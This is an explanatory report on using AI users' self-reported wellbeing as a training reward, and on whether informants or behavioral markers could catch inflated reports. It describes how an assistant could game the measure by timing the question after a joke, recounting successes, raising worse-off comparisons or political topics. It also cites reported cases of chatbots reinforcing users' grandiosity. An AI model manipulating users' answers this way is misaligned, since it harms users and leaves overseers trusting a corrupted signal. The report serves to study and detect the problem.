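# Checking self-reported user wellbeing against informant reports and behavioral markers

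## Why a wellbeing self-report used as a reward needs a second source

Subjective wellbeing is a person's own evaluation of how their life is going. Psychologists and statistical offices measure it mostly through self-reports, which are people's answers to questions about their own wellbeing. *Measuring subjective well-being* (OECD, 2025) reports that by 2023 close to 90% of the countries in the OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies, collected life-satisfaction data in national household surveys. Governments use the answers to follow trends and evaluate policies. Some researchers now propose that developers of AI assistants also ask users how their lives are going and train the assistants to do well on that measure.

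Using self-reported wellbeing as a reward carries a risk that an ordinary survey does not. The assistant talks to the user, perhaps every day, and could learn to raise the self-report without improving the user's life. To detect this, a developer or regulator would need a cross-check, meaning a second source of evidence to compare with the self-reports. One candidate is an informant, a friend, relative, partner or colleague who rates the user's wellbeing. Another is a behavioral marker, a recorded behavior such as hours slept or steps taken that is treated as a sign of wellbeing. Both have errors of their own, and it is far from obvious that they can detect when self-reports rise but wellbeing does not.

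### What the questions ask

The shortest measure is a single question. The OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) recommends the wording "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?", with answers from 0 (not at all satisfied) to 10 (completely satisfied). The OECD chose "these days" because it wants people to give a considered judgment of their life rather than report their mood at the moment. It measures mood with separate questions about how happy, worried, calm or sad the person felt yesterday. It considers these suitable only for surveys of at least 2,000 people, since any one person may have had an unusual day.

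Longer scales contain several versions of much the same question. Ed Diener and three colleagues published a widely used one in 1985. Its English form, *Satisfaction with Life Scale* (2024), consists of five statements, among them "I am satisfied with my life" and "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing." Respondents rate each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), so totals run from 5 to 35, with 20 as neutral and 31 or more as extremely satisfied. The extra items may add less than one would expect. *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being* (Lucas, 2018) reports that single questions and longer scales correlate about equally well with other things that ought to go with a good life, which makes a single question tempting for an assistant that has to ask often.

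### From an answer to a reward

Reinforcement learning gives each of a system's outputs a numerical score, called the reward, and adjusts the system's internal parameters to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers already train assistants on human preferences this way. Raters compare two responses, and training makes responses like the preferred one more frequent. Because training uses only the score, any behavior that produces a high score will spread, whether or not the designers intended it. This can happen without any plan to deceive anyone.

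Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), at the University of Toronto and Purdue University, argue in *Position* that raters judge a response on the spot, while the effects of advice about a relationship or a career appear weeks later. For example, a user might keep asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. Each comforting answer scores well by itself, but a few weeks of them can lead the user to put off looking honestly at the situation. They propose that providers offer at least one opt-in mode optimized and evaluated for long-term wellbeing. The user would choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge, collaborator or coach. The assistant could push back if it gave its reasons, and the user could overrule it.

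They suggest testing whether such a mode works with opt-in follow-ups days or weeks after a conversation. Developers would use the follow-ups first for evaluation and then, "where validated", as training signals. For study-level evaluation, they name the Satisfaction With Life Scale, the PERMA Profiler (a questionnaire on several dimensions of flourishing), and outcomes specific to the decision in question. Because late answers are sparse, they also consider training a second model to predict the outcome from part of a conversation, and using its predictions as the reward where answers are missing. Besides self-reports, the training would target truthfulness and the user's agency separately, and would set explicit limits on manipulation.

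The proposal is careful, but a bound on manipulation is only as reliable as the method for detecting it, and much depends on what "validated" means.

Anderson and colleagues write that existing alignment agendas do not make long-term wellbeing a target of post-training, the stage in which developers shape a finished language model into an assistant. This is a single sentence in a paper arguing for a change, and it is about research agendas, so it cannot settle what companies do in their own training runs. On this evidence, no developer is known to reward an assistant for its users' wellbeing reports, but some may. The danger is therefore best read as a prediction about a proposed method.

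### Raising the answer alone

Inflation is a rise in reported wellbeing with no matching rise in actual wellbeing. An example would be a user's rating going from 6 to 7 because the assistant asked just after making him laugh, if his work, sleep and usual state of mind have not changed.

Survey methodologists' advice on avoiding biased wellbeing answers could also be used to produce them. The OECD advises placing wellbeing questions near the start of a survey, and never straight after questions that stir strong emotion or that respondents might use as a cue, such as those about income, employment status, victimisation or anything that alludes to social rankings. An assistant that controlled the conversation before the wellbeing question could instead ask it late, straight after raising a topic likely to sway the answer.

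Early studies suggested that a system rewarded for self-reported wellbeing could gain a lot by improving users' mood when they answer. In two 1983 experiments, Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore found that people reported much higher life satisfaction after writing about a happy event or when researchers contacted them in pleasant weather. Similar studies typically found effects of 1 to 2.5 standard deviations, which Lucas considers too large to be plausible, and averaged 11 participants per condition. Nine replications with samples five to ten times as large put the effect at about 0.15 standard deviations, and most of the individual results were not statistically significant. A study of almost a million Americans found no systematic effect of the weather.

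Self-reported wellbeing may also depend on whom people compare themselves with at the time. *Salience of comparison standards and the activation of social norms* (1990) reports two experiments with 90 university students, who judged themselves happier in the presence of someone worse off, and more so when the situation drew their attention to that person. The samples are as small as those in the mood studies, so the size of the effect is just as doubtful. In their review, *Reports of subjective well-being* (1999), Schwarz and Fritz Strack accept the general tendency but warn that social comparison is more complicated than common sense would suggest. An assistant could exploit even a weak tendency by bringing up people who are worse off than the user, such as a cousin going through a divorce.

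Better evidence comes from Deaton and Stone (2016), who found in *Understanding context effects for a measure of life evaluation* that survey respondents rated their lives lower if they had been randomly assigned to answer political questions first. A question about the direction of the United States lowered ratings only among people who disapproved of that direction. An assistant that remembers a user's opinions is therefore well placed to know which topics to avoid.

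Context effects are probably mostly too small to spoil wellbeing surveys, as Lucas concludes from the replications, but training can exploit even a small effect when the ratings are used as a reward. If ratings on the 0 to 10 scale have a standard deviation of 2 points (a round number for illustration), an effect of 0.15 standard deviations is 0.3 points. An assistant might acquire a habit that helps users sleep better and raises their ratings by 0.3 points after two months. It might instead acquire a habit of recounting the week's successes just before the question, which raises the rating by 0.3 points at once. Both habits produce the same reward, but the second does so sooner and more dependably, so training will tend to find it first. An assistant could also combine several small effects and repeat them. It is unknown whether they would add up, because the experiments tested them mostly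 one at a time and on strangers.

The provider can easily fix part of this by sending the question itself, at a random hour, in fixed words, and on a separate screen. A buffer question also helps. Lucas notes that in one large survey, a single question that turned respondents' attention back to their own lives eliminated the effect of the political items. These measures would stop the assistant from raising the score with a well-timed joke. They would do much less about influence that builds up over months, such as a changed sense of whom to compare oneself with, a habit of calling a 6 a 7, or a wish not to disappoint a companion that will learn the score.

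Some of these slower changes are hard to classify. A user who stops envying his richer friends may really be better off, and since subjective wellbeing is by definition the person's own evaluation, we can't simply use an outside standard to overrule his sincere answer. The change is inflation only if it is confined to the number he gives when asked and doesn't reach the rest of his life, for example by making him worry less and enjoy his evenings more. We can't determine this from the number alone.

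### Why earlier validation may not carry over

Researchers have examined the standard scales for decades and mostly think well of them. Their case rests on a few technical ideas.

Reliability is the degree to which a measure is free of random error. If a woman answers 7 at the start of an interview and 5 at the end, and nothing has happened to her in between, the question is not very reliable. Lucas cites a study in which two answers within the same hour-long interview correlated at only .62. Lucas also cites estimates from panel surveys, which question the same people year after year. In these estimates, the reliability of a single life-satisfaction question is around .67 to .75.

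Validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. If a man rates his wellbeing 8 every month because a lower score would feel like admitting failure, his answers are reliable, in the sense that they are consistent, but they are not a valid measure of his wellbeing.

Convergent validity is agreement between different measures of the same thing, preferably ones that use different methods. If a man rates his life highly and his sister, asked separately, says he is doing well, that is a small piece of convergent evidence. Agreement between self-reports and informant reports is moderate, with an average correlation of .42 in one meta-analysis that Lucas cites.

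Shared error is error that affects two sources in the same way, so they can agree and both be wrong. If a user has told his sister all month how wonderful things are, her rating of his wellbeing may only repeat his own. Two questionnaires completed by the same person have a similar weakness, because a tendency to choose high numbers will raise both scores.

All the validation evidence comes from people whom nobody was systematically trying to influence. Life satisfaction goes with income and predicts suicidal behavior because, in ordinary conditions, one of the main causes of a high answer is a life that is going well. Training adds a new cause. Write the reported score as

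R = W + B + E

where W is actual wellbeing, B is whatever pushes the answer up or down without touching wellbeing, and E is random error. In an ordinary survey B is a nuisance that varies from person to person for reasons unconnected with the survey's results. Once R is the reward, training favors any behavior that raises W + B, and it has no preference between the two terms. Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target, describes the general pattern.

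More data will not help, because averaging over a hundred thousand users makes the random error E negligible but leaves the bias B unchanged. Repeating the usual validation study will not help either. If three users would have answered 4, 6 and 8, and the assistant adds one point of pure inflation to each answer, they answer 5, 7 and 9. The average rises by a point, but every correlation between their answers and their incomes, their health or their sisters' ratings stays the same, so the scale still passes its old tests. A second source could expose the inflation if it should have risen along with the answers and did not. This is the difficulty with "where validated" in the proposal of Anderson and colleagues, since a scale validated before training can become invalid during training.

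### A trial of advice and wellbeing

The best available evidence on how people respond to an assistant's personal advice is a randomised trial run mainly by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). In July 2025, the researchers recruited 2,302 people, broadly representative of the UK population. Each had one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. In eight of the nine conditions, participants talked about a problem with health, work or relationships; in the control condition, they talked about a hobby. The eight advice conditions varied in how much the model's instructions stressed safety, how concrete its advice should be, and whether it had personal information about the participant. Participants completed several mood and wellbeing questionnaires before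 the conversation, straight after it, and again two to three weeks later, when about 95% returned. The researchers combined the questionnaires into one wellbeing score.

At follow-up, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. But their wellbeing scores were 0.09 lower than the hobby group's right after the conversation (95% interval 0.03 to 0.15 lower), and two to three weeks later the difference was 0.02, indistinguishable from zero. Participants whose model had personal information scored 0.05 higher at follow-up than those whose model had none, but about the same as the hobby group.

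A developer who used scores collected at the end of each conversation as a reward would have favored hobby talk over help with problems, because of a difference that disappeared within three weeks. The effects are also tiny. If the combined score has a standard deviation near one, as such scores usually do, the benefit of personal information is about a third of the effect of a change of mood on life-satisfaction ratings in the large replications, so real gains of that size would be easy to fake.

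The choice of question also mattered. When Luettgau and colleagues asked "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?", people who reported following the advice scored it about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who did not, and the gap was just as large in the hobby group. Followers also improved more on the wellbeing score in both groups. Following advice of any kind may do people good. Or, as the researchers suggest, people inclined to say they followed advice may also be inclined to say they feel better, in which case the two self-reports would share an error.

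The trial cannot show which reading is right because nearly all its measures, including whether people followed the advice, are self-reports. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) did record behavior. They asked participants to decide on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person, or getting no advice. Participants judged the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors, but their donations did not differ between conditions. Donating to charity is very different from resolving marriage problems, so this does not refute the 75.6%, but it does show that people can think highly of advice that does not change what they do.

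One short conversation with one model in one country also says little about heavy use over months, where the worst stories come from.

### What relatives have noticed

Anderson and colleagues summarize several such stories, which Futurism and TechCrunch published in 2025. Families described weeks of growing reliance on a chatbot, along with social withdrawal, sleep loss and increasing grandiosity. In some cases spouses and friends called emergency services, and the user was involuntarily hospitalized or jailed. In another account, a speculative late-night chat turned into an all-consuming project, and the assistant kept reinforcing the user's sense of progress and urgency while their sleep and eating deteriorated over several days.

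These accounts suggest why an outside view might help. A man in a grandiose state who believes he is about to make a great discovery could well rate his life a 9, while his wife, who knows he has been awake for most of three nights, would rate it lower. A phone or wristband might also record sleep loss and withdrawal.

These accounts are weak evidence. Journalists wrote about these families because things ended badly, the relatives were looking back knowing how things had ended, and nobody counted the heavy users whose families saw nothing wrong or worried for no reason. Nobody knows how the users would have answered a wellbeing scale at the time, either. It is also hard to tell what caused a decline, because people get worse for many reasons. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, roughly 6 to 8% of participants in each condition moved into the clinical range on a short depression or anxiety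 questionnaire, or clearly worsened on it, between the first session and the follow-up. The rate was much the same whether they had talked about their problems or their hobbies. A relative who correctly notices a decline in a chatbot user may therefore easily be wrong about its cause.

Relatives can also miss the decline altogether. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026), an NPR report, describes a 29-year-old woman who confided her suicidal thoughts to a chatbot before her death but did not tell her parents, her therapist or her best friend. Any of them answering a survey about how she was doing would have done so without knowing about those thoughts.

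## How far friends and relatives agree with self-reports

Informants cannot observe how satisfied another person is with life, so they have to estimate it. Their estimates depend partly on what they see and hear, and partly on who they are.

### How an informant reaches a rating

A woman asked to rate her brother's life satisfaction from 0 to 10 may rely partly on what she has observed, such as that he laughs less than he used to or sounds flat on the phone. Sandvik, Diener and Seidlitz (2009), in *Subjective Well-Being*, consider such cues valuable because people have less control over their tone of voice than over their answers to a questionnaire. But she can notice them only when she sees or hears him. Berrocal, Concepcion and colleagues (2020), in *Complementing Human Behavior Assessment by Leveraging Personal Ubiquitous Devices and Social Links*, asked people to rate a friend or relative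 several times a day. One rater usually relied on her friend's face and tone, but had only the friend's text messages on days when they didn't meet.

The brother also tells his sister things, so her rating will partly repeat his own opinion, and she may pass that opinion on to their parents. In 1986, Sandvik and colleagues collected ratings of 130 University of Illinois students from at least seven informants each, including three relatives and three friends. Ratings of the same student correlated .65 on average between two relatives, .49 between two friends, and only .32 between a relative and a friend. Relatives and friends see a student in different settings, but the researchers point out that members of the same group may also agree because they talk to each other about the student.

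An informant who has neither seen nor heard how someone feels may judge by his circumstances and assume, for example, that a man who has just won a promotion is happy. There is weak evidence of this in the Illinois data, where informants' ratings correlated .29 with the students' grades, while the students' own answers on four standard wellbeing scales correlated between .04 and .17 with their grades. With only about 120 students, the difference could be chance, but it is consistent with parents and friends taking good grades as a sign that a student is happy.

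An informant's own feelings can also affect their ratings. Gere and Schimmack (2011) had 97 married couples rate themselves and each other, and found that some of what a person's ratings of their spouse's temperament and wellbeing had in common came from the rater. A wife may rate everything about her husband a little higher when she feels fond of him and a little lower after a quarrel. The informant's stress may also affect agreement. *Determinants of agreement between self-reported and parent-assessed quality of life for children* (Ellert, Ravens-Sieberer and colleagues, 2011) cites research on 500 children with cerebral palsy in which the gap between a parent's rating and the child's own was related to the parent's stress.

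### Rewording the questions

Researchers usually turn a self-report scale into an informant scale by changing the pronouns. Chrystal, Chen and colleagues did this with the Satisfaction With Life Scale in an exercise trial with older adults (*Participant versus informant reports of changes in social, emotional, and financial functioning*, 2026). "So far I have gotten the important things I want in life" became "So far they have gotten the important things they want in life." Informants answered by telephone on the same seven-point scale, and their answers to the five statements were nearly as consistent with one another as the participants' answers were.

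The new wording is harder for the informant to answer than the old one was for the participant, because the informant has to know what the other person wants as well as what that person has. It also leaves some doubt about whose standards apply. A father may think his son's life is a mess but know that his son is content with it. Subjective wellbeing is the person's own evaluation, so a developer would want the father to report his son's view, and the instructions should make that clear.

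Berrocal and colleagues asked participants how much stress they were "experiencing" but asked their peers how much stress the participant was "projecting", which is a different question. If a man hides his stress well, he could answer 8 and his wife 2, and both answers would be right. A developer who used this wording could not treat every disagreement as an error by the user or the informant.

The answer options also need to match. In the exercise trial, participants answered questions about handling their money with yes or no, while informants chose among five options from "always" to "never". Chrystal and colleagues had to reduce the five options to two to compare the answers. The resulting scales had reliabilities of only .46 and .42, and the researchers suspect that reducing the options caused this.

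### How close the agreement is

The average correlation of .42 that Lucas cites comes from a meta-analysis of 81 correlations in 44 independent samples, covering 8,897 people. The 99% interval ran from .39 to .45, so the average is fairly certain.

A correlation of this size is informative about groups but much less so about one person. If users' ratings on the 0 to 10 scale have a standard deviation of 2 points, someone guessing a user's rating with no information would typically miss by about 2 points, and someone who knew the informant's rating would still miss by about 1.8. If the ratings are roughly normally distributed, informant ratings will put two randomly chosen users in the same order as their self-ratings about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When a user and an informant disagree, either could be wrong, since *The Validity of Well-Being Measures* (2019) estimates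 that self-ratings and informant ratings are about equally accurate.

In the meta-analysis, agreement was highest for life satisfaction and happiness, lower for positive feelings, and lowest for negative feelings. People probably try harder to hide sadness and worry. This makes informants less useful for checking self-reports, because they need to recognize cases like a user who still worries every night after his rating has gone up.

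Agreement was also higher when the people being rated were older, when there were several informants, and when the questionnaire was longer. Lucas found that extra items add little elsewhere, but they do seem to help in comparisons with informants. A developer who sends one short question to one friend of a 20-year-old user should therefore expect a correlation below .42.

#### The number of informants

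Averaging several informants cancels some of their individual mistakes. If one informant's rating correlates r with the self-report, and any two informants' ratings correlate q with each other, the average of k informants correlates with the self-report at

r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)q))

In the study by Sandvik and colleagues, the average of a student's informants correlated .58 with the student's own answers on two of the four standard scales, .54 on another and .34 on the last, which was also the least reliable. If each student had three relatives and four friends as informants, the correlations between pairs of informants average about .42. Using that average and the .58 for seven informants, the formula gives rough estimates of .41 for one informant, close to the average in the meta-analysis, and .52 for three. The correlation cannot rise above about .64, however many informants take part.

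Adding informants eventually stops helping because they make some of the same mistakes. If a student acts cheerful around everyone, a tenth friend will be as mistaken as the first. Three informants provide most of the benefit, but even three is a lot to ask of every user. Using fewer may not be worth the trouble. Sandvik and colleagues report that in 1976 the psychologists Frank Andrews and Stephen Withey found low correlations between self-reports and ratings from two or three informants, and concluded that such ratings were unlikely to be useful.

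#### Partners, parents and friends

Research on loneliness shows that the type of informant makes a difference. Loneliness is narrower than life satisfaction, but it is close to the social withdrawal that families of some heavy chatbot users described. Mund, Maes and colleagues (2022), in *Would the Real Loneliness Please Stand Up?*, asked both members of 608 couples to rate their own and each other's loneliness. Self-ratings and partner ratings correlated at .42 to .55 on most scales, but at only .22 for the single statement "I feel lonely".

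Partners seem to have treated that statement differently from the rest. Their answers to it correlated at most .15 with their answers to the other questions about the same person's loneliness. Mund and colleagues suggest that calling one's partner lonely may threaten one's self-image. A husband can admit that his wife often feels left out without admitting that his company is not enough. A cross-check that relies on partners should therefore avoid asking directly whether the person is lonely, even though that is the shortest question.

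In a separate sample of 160 people, mostly students, Mund and colleagues averaged the ratings from each person's one to six informants, about half of whom were friends. Agreement with self-ratings ranged from .49 to .61. Mund and colleagues also cite earlier research on students with partners, in which self-ratings of loneliness correlated .66 with the partner's rating, .43 with a parent's and .37 with a friend's. Berrocal and colleagues summarize a similar pattern for personality and emotional traits. Watson, Hubbard and Wiese compared 74 married couples, 136 dating couples and 279 pairs of friends, and found the closest agreement among the married couples.

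Partners see more of a person's life than friends do, which is a reason to trust them as a check on self-reports. But they also hear more about it from the person, so their reports may be less independent. The correlations between partner reports and self-reports don't show how much of the agreement comes from what partners saw and how much from what they were told.

#### Global ratings and diaries

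*Comparing the Reliability and Validity of Global Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being* (Hudson, Anusic and colleagues, 2020) compared global ratings with the day reconstruction method, in which people divide the previous day into episodes and rate how they felt in each. Some researchers have hoped this method would avoid the weaknesses of global questions. In both studies, informants agreed with the global ratings as well as or better than with the episode ratings, and the global ratings were also more stable over a month. If people answered global questions carelessly and rated episodes accurately, informants might be expected to agree better with the episode ratings.

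The result is encouraging for a developer who wants to ask only a short global question, but it does not show that global answers are more accurate about a given week. A friend knows roughly how someone's life is going but has little idea how they felt at lunch on Tuesday, so the friend's rating will naturally resemble the answer to the global question.

#### Parents and children

Ellert and colleagues compared the answers of 6,388 children aged 11 to 17 with those of their parents in KiGGS, a national health survey in Germany. Both completed a 24-item questionnaire about the child's quality of life over the past week. Parents' and children's total scores correlated at .49. The correlations were between .41 and .47 for physical health, family, friends and school, but only .32 for psychological wellbeing and .27 for self-esteem. Ellert and colleagues note that parents easily recognize behavior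 problems but may miss sadness or tension.

The averages differed too. On a scale from 0 to 100, parents rated their children's self-esteem 9 points higher than the children did, family life 5.5 points lower, and psychological wellbeing about 2 points lower. In every area, parents who reported behavior problems, or who described the child's health as less than very good, were more likely to give a lower rating than the child did. Some parents may have known something that the child would not admit, while others may have let one worry affect all their answers.

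Gaps like these vary with the informant. In the study by Mund and colleagues, partners rated each other as lonelier than they rated themselves, by 0.14 to 0.31 standard deviations. Earlier studies had found that parents and friends tend to underestimate loneliness. In the exercise trial, self-reports and informant reports of life satisfaction had the same average at the start, 5.11 out of 7.

Correlations don't reflect such gaps. But a developer has to watch the averages, because inflation that adds a point to everybody's answer shows only as a change in the gap between the average self-report and the average informant rating. A constant gap would do no harm, since parents who always rate self-esteem 9 points too high can still raise their ratings by 5 points when self-esteem rises by 5. However, the informants have to notice when wellbeing changes, and the developer has to keep the same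 informants from one survey to the next, because replacing some of the partners with friends could shift the average by itself.

### Whether informants notice change

Informants could agree quite well with self-reports without noticing any change in a person's wellbeing. In *Most People's Life Satisfaction Matches Their Personality Traits*, Mõttus, Realo and colleagues (2024) combined self-ratings and informant ratings from Estonian, Russian and English-speaking samples totaling more than 22,000 people. After correcting for individual raters' errors, they found that personality traits predicted life satisfaction with a correlation of about .80 to .90. They also estimated that life satisfaction correlated .70 with itself across roughly ten years.

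A friend who knows that someone is calm, sociable and well organized can therefore make a decent guess at that person's life satisfaction without having seen them for a year. The guess would count as agreement in most of the studies above, but it would not show whether the person's life has improved since they began using an assistant.

People have some idea of whether they have become happier, while informants have less information to judge by. *Do We Know Whether We're Happier?* (2022) reports that people who agreed more strongly that their wellbeing had improved over the past year tended to show larger increases in their wellbeing ratings over that year.

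#### Differences between younger and older children

Ellert and colleagues published the average ratings of 11- to 13-year-olds and 14- to 17-year-olds in the German survey. The difference between the two groups gives an indirect indication of what informants pick up.

| Area | Difference in children's own ratings | Difference in parents' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| School | −7.0 | −6.1 |
| Physical health | −5.8 | −2.2 |
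| Friends | −4.7 | +0.5 |
| Family | −3.3 | −0.1 |
| Psychological wellbeing | −2.8 | −0.2 |
| Self-esteem | +3.7 | −0.4 |

The older children rated school much lower than the younger ones did, and the gap between the two groups of parents was almost as large. This may be because parents get school reports and hear from teachers. For friends, family, psychological wellbeing and self-esteem, the parents' ratings hardly differed between the age groups, although the children's did.

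These are different children at one point in time, so nobody's rating changed. Perhaps the parents were right, and teenagers are just more willing than 11-year-olds to criticize their friends and families on a questionnaire, even though they get on with them equally well. A developer would face the same puzzle if users' ratings changed but their informants' ratings did not.

#### An exercise trial with older adults

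To see whether informants notice change, researchers need to collect self-reports and informant reports before and after something that should improve people's lives. Chrystal and colleagues note that relatively few studies have done this with social and behavioral outcomes. Their trial enrolled 273 inactive people in Colorado with an average age of 68. Those who continued did about 30 minutes of supervised exercise three times a week for 16 weeks. The informants were mostly partners or relatives and had known the participants for an average of 33 years. At the start, 117 informants responded. At the end, 84 informants and 160 participants did.

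Informants' first ratings of participants' life satisfaction predicted the participants' self-ratings after the program. Each additional point in the informant's rating was associated with a self-rating 0.17 points higher (p = .01). Participants' first self-ratings did not predict informants' later ratings (coefficient = 0.01). The researchers suggest that informants may sense something about a person's wellbeing before the person recognizes it.

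That would be a remarkable ability, and there is a simpler explanation. Suppose a woman's first answer was unusually low because she had slept badly, while her husband gave her his usual rating. She would probably move back toward her normal level the next time, and so toward his rating. His rating would therefore help predict her next answer even if her life had not changed and he had noticed nothing. The trial also does not firmly establish a difference between the two directions, because the test comparing them gave p = .10.

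The statistical model makes the figures hard to interpret. It sets everyone's earlier ratings to zero at the first survey and uses their real values only at the second, while also estimating a separate general level for each person. This mixes up how high people score with how much they change. It may explain why participants who began with higher life satisfaction seemed to end with slightly lower satisfaction (a coefficient of −0.12, p = .07), even though one would expect people who are satisfied in spring to be fairly satisfied in summer.

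The results on handling money show that the coefficients can be misleading. Chrystal and colleagues report that participants' ratings of their own financial capacity fell by 0.55 while informants' ratings of it rose by 0.55, on a scale from 0 to 1. These figures apply to a hypothetical person whose first ratings were all zero. The informants' average actually started at 0.98, so it could rise by at most 0.02. With the actual starting averages in the model, both changes are close to zero, and the apparent disagreement between participants and informants disappears.

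The trial also had no untreated group. All participants exercised, at one of two intensities, and the researchers combined the two groups for this analysis. Even if participants and informants had both reported clear improvement, the cause might have been the season, or the belief that exercise does people good, which participants and their spouses probably shared. More than half of the participants had no informant at the start, and the couples and families who answered twice may have been closer than the others. The trial therefore gives little evidence about whether informants notice modest improvements. For a developer, it is mainly useful as a model of what data to collect.

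#### Ratings several times a day

Berrocal and colleagues looked at much shorter periods. In their method, peer-ceived momentary assessment, a phone app asks a person at random moments how they feel, and asks a chosen friend or relative to rate that person at about the same time. They ran it for four weeks in Geneva, with up to eight prompts a day, and for four weeks around Stanford University, with three prompts a day. Across the two studies, 20 participants had at least one peer, and there were 27 peers in all.

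Both people rated the same participant day after day, so the correlation within each pair shows whether their ratings rose and fell together. Mostly, they did so only weakly. For stress in Geneva, the correlations ranged from −.25 to .50 across 20 pairs, with a median of about .13. At Stanford, where participants also rated how well they were from 0 to 10, the seven correlations for that question ranged from −.17 to .83, with a median of .28. The correlation for any single pair is very uncertain because the ratings covered only four weeks, so the .83 may reflect an unusually perceptive friend or just chance.

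Berrocal and colleagues also counted how often both ratings moved in the same direction from one day to the next. Same-day changes matched about as often as expected by chance. When a match on the following day also counted, the share rose to about 73% in Geneva and 79% at Stanford. Two tries at a coin toss succeed at least once 75% of the time, so the higher figures are no evidence that the peers noticed anything, although the researchers call them promising for spotting changes in health early.

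The participants were healthy people going through ordinary ups and downs. A serious decline over several months should be easier to see, though how easy may depend on what declines. According to Berrocal and colleagues, Neumann, Araki and Gutterman reviewed 24 publications on older people and found that relatives and caregivers agreed fairly well with them about physical health, daily functioning and mental sharpness, but less well about emotional wellbeing.

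Repeated questions can also change the relationship between informant and participant. One peer in Geneva reported wondering whether the participant was doing well, and writing to her more often, because of the study. Such contact may benefit participants, so a developer who asks informants about only some of an assistant's users could make those users better off than the rest and then credit the assistant with the difference.

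An unchanged informant rating is therefore hard to interpret. If users' self-reports rise by half a point after an update to the assistant but their informants' ratings stay flat, the assistant may have inflated the self-reports, or the informants may have missed a real improvement. To tell which, the developer would need to know how much informants' ratings usually rise when people's lives improve by that amount. The exercise trial and the daily ratings don't provide that figure, and without it, the developer can't determine which explanation is right by calculating how many users to survey.

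### Users without an informant

Many people cannot supply an informant, or do not want to. Mund and colleagues asked the 697 people in their first sample for the contact details of up to six others, but obtained ratings for only 160 of the 697. In Geneva, five of the 18 people who first joined the study by Berrocal and colleagues left because they could not find a peer. At Stanford, only seven of 18 ended up with a peer.

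Mund and colleagues found that lonelier people had ratings from fewer informants (average correlation −.23). If a developer compared self-reports with informant ratings only where both existed, the comparison would leave out a disproportionate number of lonely users. An assistant could be inflating those users' self-reports without the comparison revealing it. A user who gradually stopped seeing his friends could also drop out of the comparison, because the friend who rated him in January might no longer know him well enough to do so in June.

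## What agreement between raters says about accuracy

The average correlation of .42 measures how closely self-reports and informant ratings agree. A developer needs to know how closely each of them matches the user's actual wellbeing, which the correlation doesn't measure. Psychologists estimate this by making assumptions about raters' mistakes, and the accuracy of their estimates depends on how accurate those assumptions are.

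### From agreement to validity

A validity coefficient is the correlation between a measure and the thing it is meant to measure. Its square is the share of valid variance, which is the proportion of the variance in people's scores that reflects real differences between them. Nobody can calculate the coefficient directly for wellbeing, because the true values are unknown. Campbell and Fiske, in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959), described validation as typically "a confirmation by independent measurement procedures", and a little algebra shows why the independence matters.

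Put everyone's scores on a scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and write

S = aW + e

I = bW + f

where S is the self-report, I the informant's rating, W actual wellbeing, and e and f the two raters' errors, which are unrelated to W. On this scale a and b are the validity coefficients, and the correlation between S and I is the average of S × I across people. Multiplying out gives a term that averages ab, two terms that average zero because they pair W with an error, and the average of e × f. So

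r = ab + c

where c is the contribution of shared error. If the raters err independently, c is zero and the correlation is the product of the two validity coefficients. With r = .42 and two equally valid raters, each has a validity of √.42, or about .65, and 42% of the variance in each rating is valid.

The raters need not be equally valid, though. A self-report with a validity of .84 and an informant with .50 would also produce .42, and so would the reverse. For this reason Schimmack (2021), in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, asks for at least three independent methods. Three raters give three correlations, which is enough to solve for three validity coefficients. His article includes ratings of how well children listen, which researchers had collected to study attention disorders. Mothers' and fathers' ratings correlated .558, mothers' and teachers' .450, and fathers' and teachers'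 .436. Multiplying the two correlations that involve mothers and dividing by the third leaves the square of the mothers' validity:

(.558 × .450) / .436 = .576

The square root is .76. The same calculation gives .74 for fathers and .59 for teachers.

On these figures parents are better judges than teachers, but some of the parents' agreement may be shared error, because they live together and talk about their child. Error that two raters share raises the accuracy estimates for both of them and lowers the estimate for the third. If shared error accounts for .10 of the parents' .558 agreement, the estimates become .69 for mothers, .67 for fathers and .65 for teachers, and the parents' advantage almost disappears.

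Shared error can't be detected with only two raters. Suppose a man and his wife each have a validity of .50, which would produce a correlation of .25, and shared error adds .17. Applying the simple formula to the resulting .42 would give 42% valid variance for each rater, when the true figure is 25%.

### A study of 335 families

*The Validity of Well-Being Measures* (Zou, Schimmack and Gere, first published in 2013) used several raters to estimate how valid wellbeing ratings are. The researchers recruited 335 University of Toronto students who lived with both biological parents. Each student, mother and father rated their own wellbeing and that of the other two over the past six months. Most filled in the forms in separate rooms at the laboratory. The rest filled them in at home and sealed them in signed envelopes.

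Everyone rated three statements from the Satisfaction With Life Scale and answered six questions about satisfaction with parts of life, such as health and friendships, as well as questions about how often the person had pleasant and unpleasant feelings. For the life-satisfaction statements, informants rated how the other person saw their own life, which avoids the confusion over whose standards apply. For example, a student rated whether "my father thinks that his life is close to his ideal."

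The statistical model divides each rating into three parts. The first is what a person's raters have in common, which the model treats as that person's real standing. The second is the rater's general tendency to answer favorably, which the model can estimate because this tendency raises all of that rater's answers together. If a mother rates her son's health, friendships and mood higher than he and his father do, the model attributes the difference to her. The third is error in the individual answer.

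About a third of the variance in a single rating on a single measure was valid (29% to 38%, depending on the measure). Self-ratings of life satisfaction, for example, correlated .60 with the life satisfaction that the raters jointly detected. Life satisfaction in turn correlated .96 with overall wellbeing, so the self-rating's validity as a measure of wellbeing was .96 × .60, or about .58. Zou and colleagues corrected a published correlation of .32 between household income and life satisfaction for this limited validity, and estimated that the correlation between income and actual wellbeing would be about .56. The correction assumes that the errors in people's answers are unrelated to their income.

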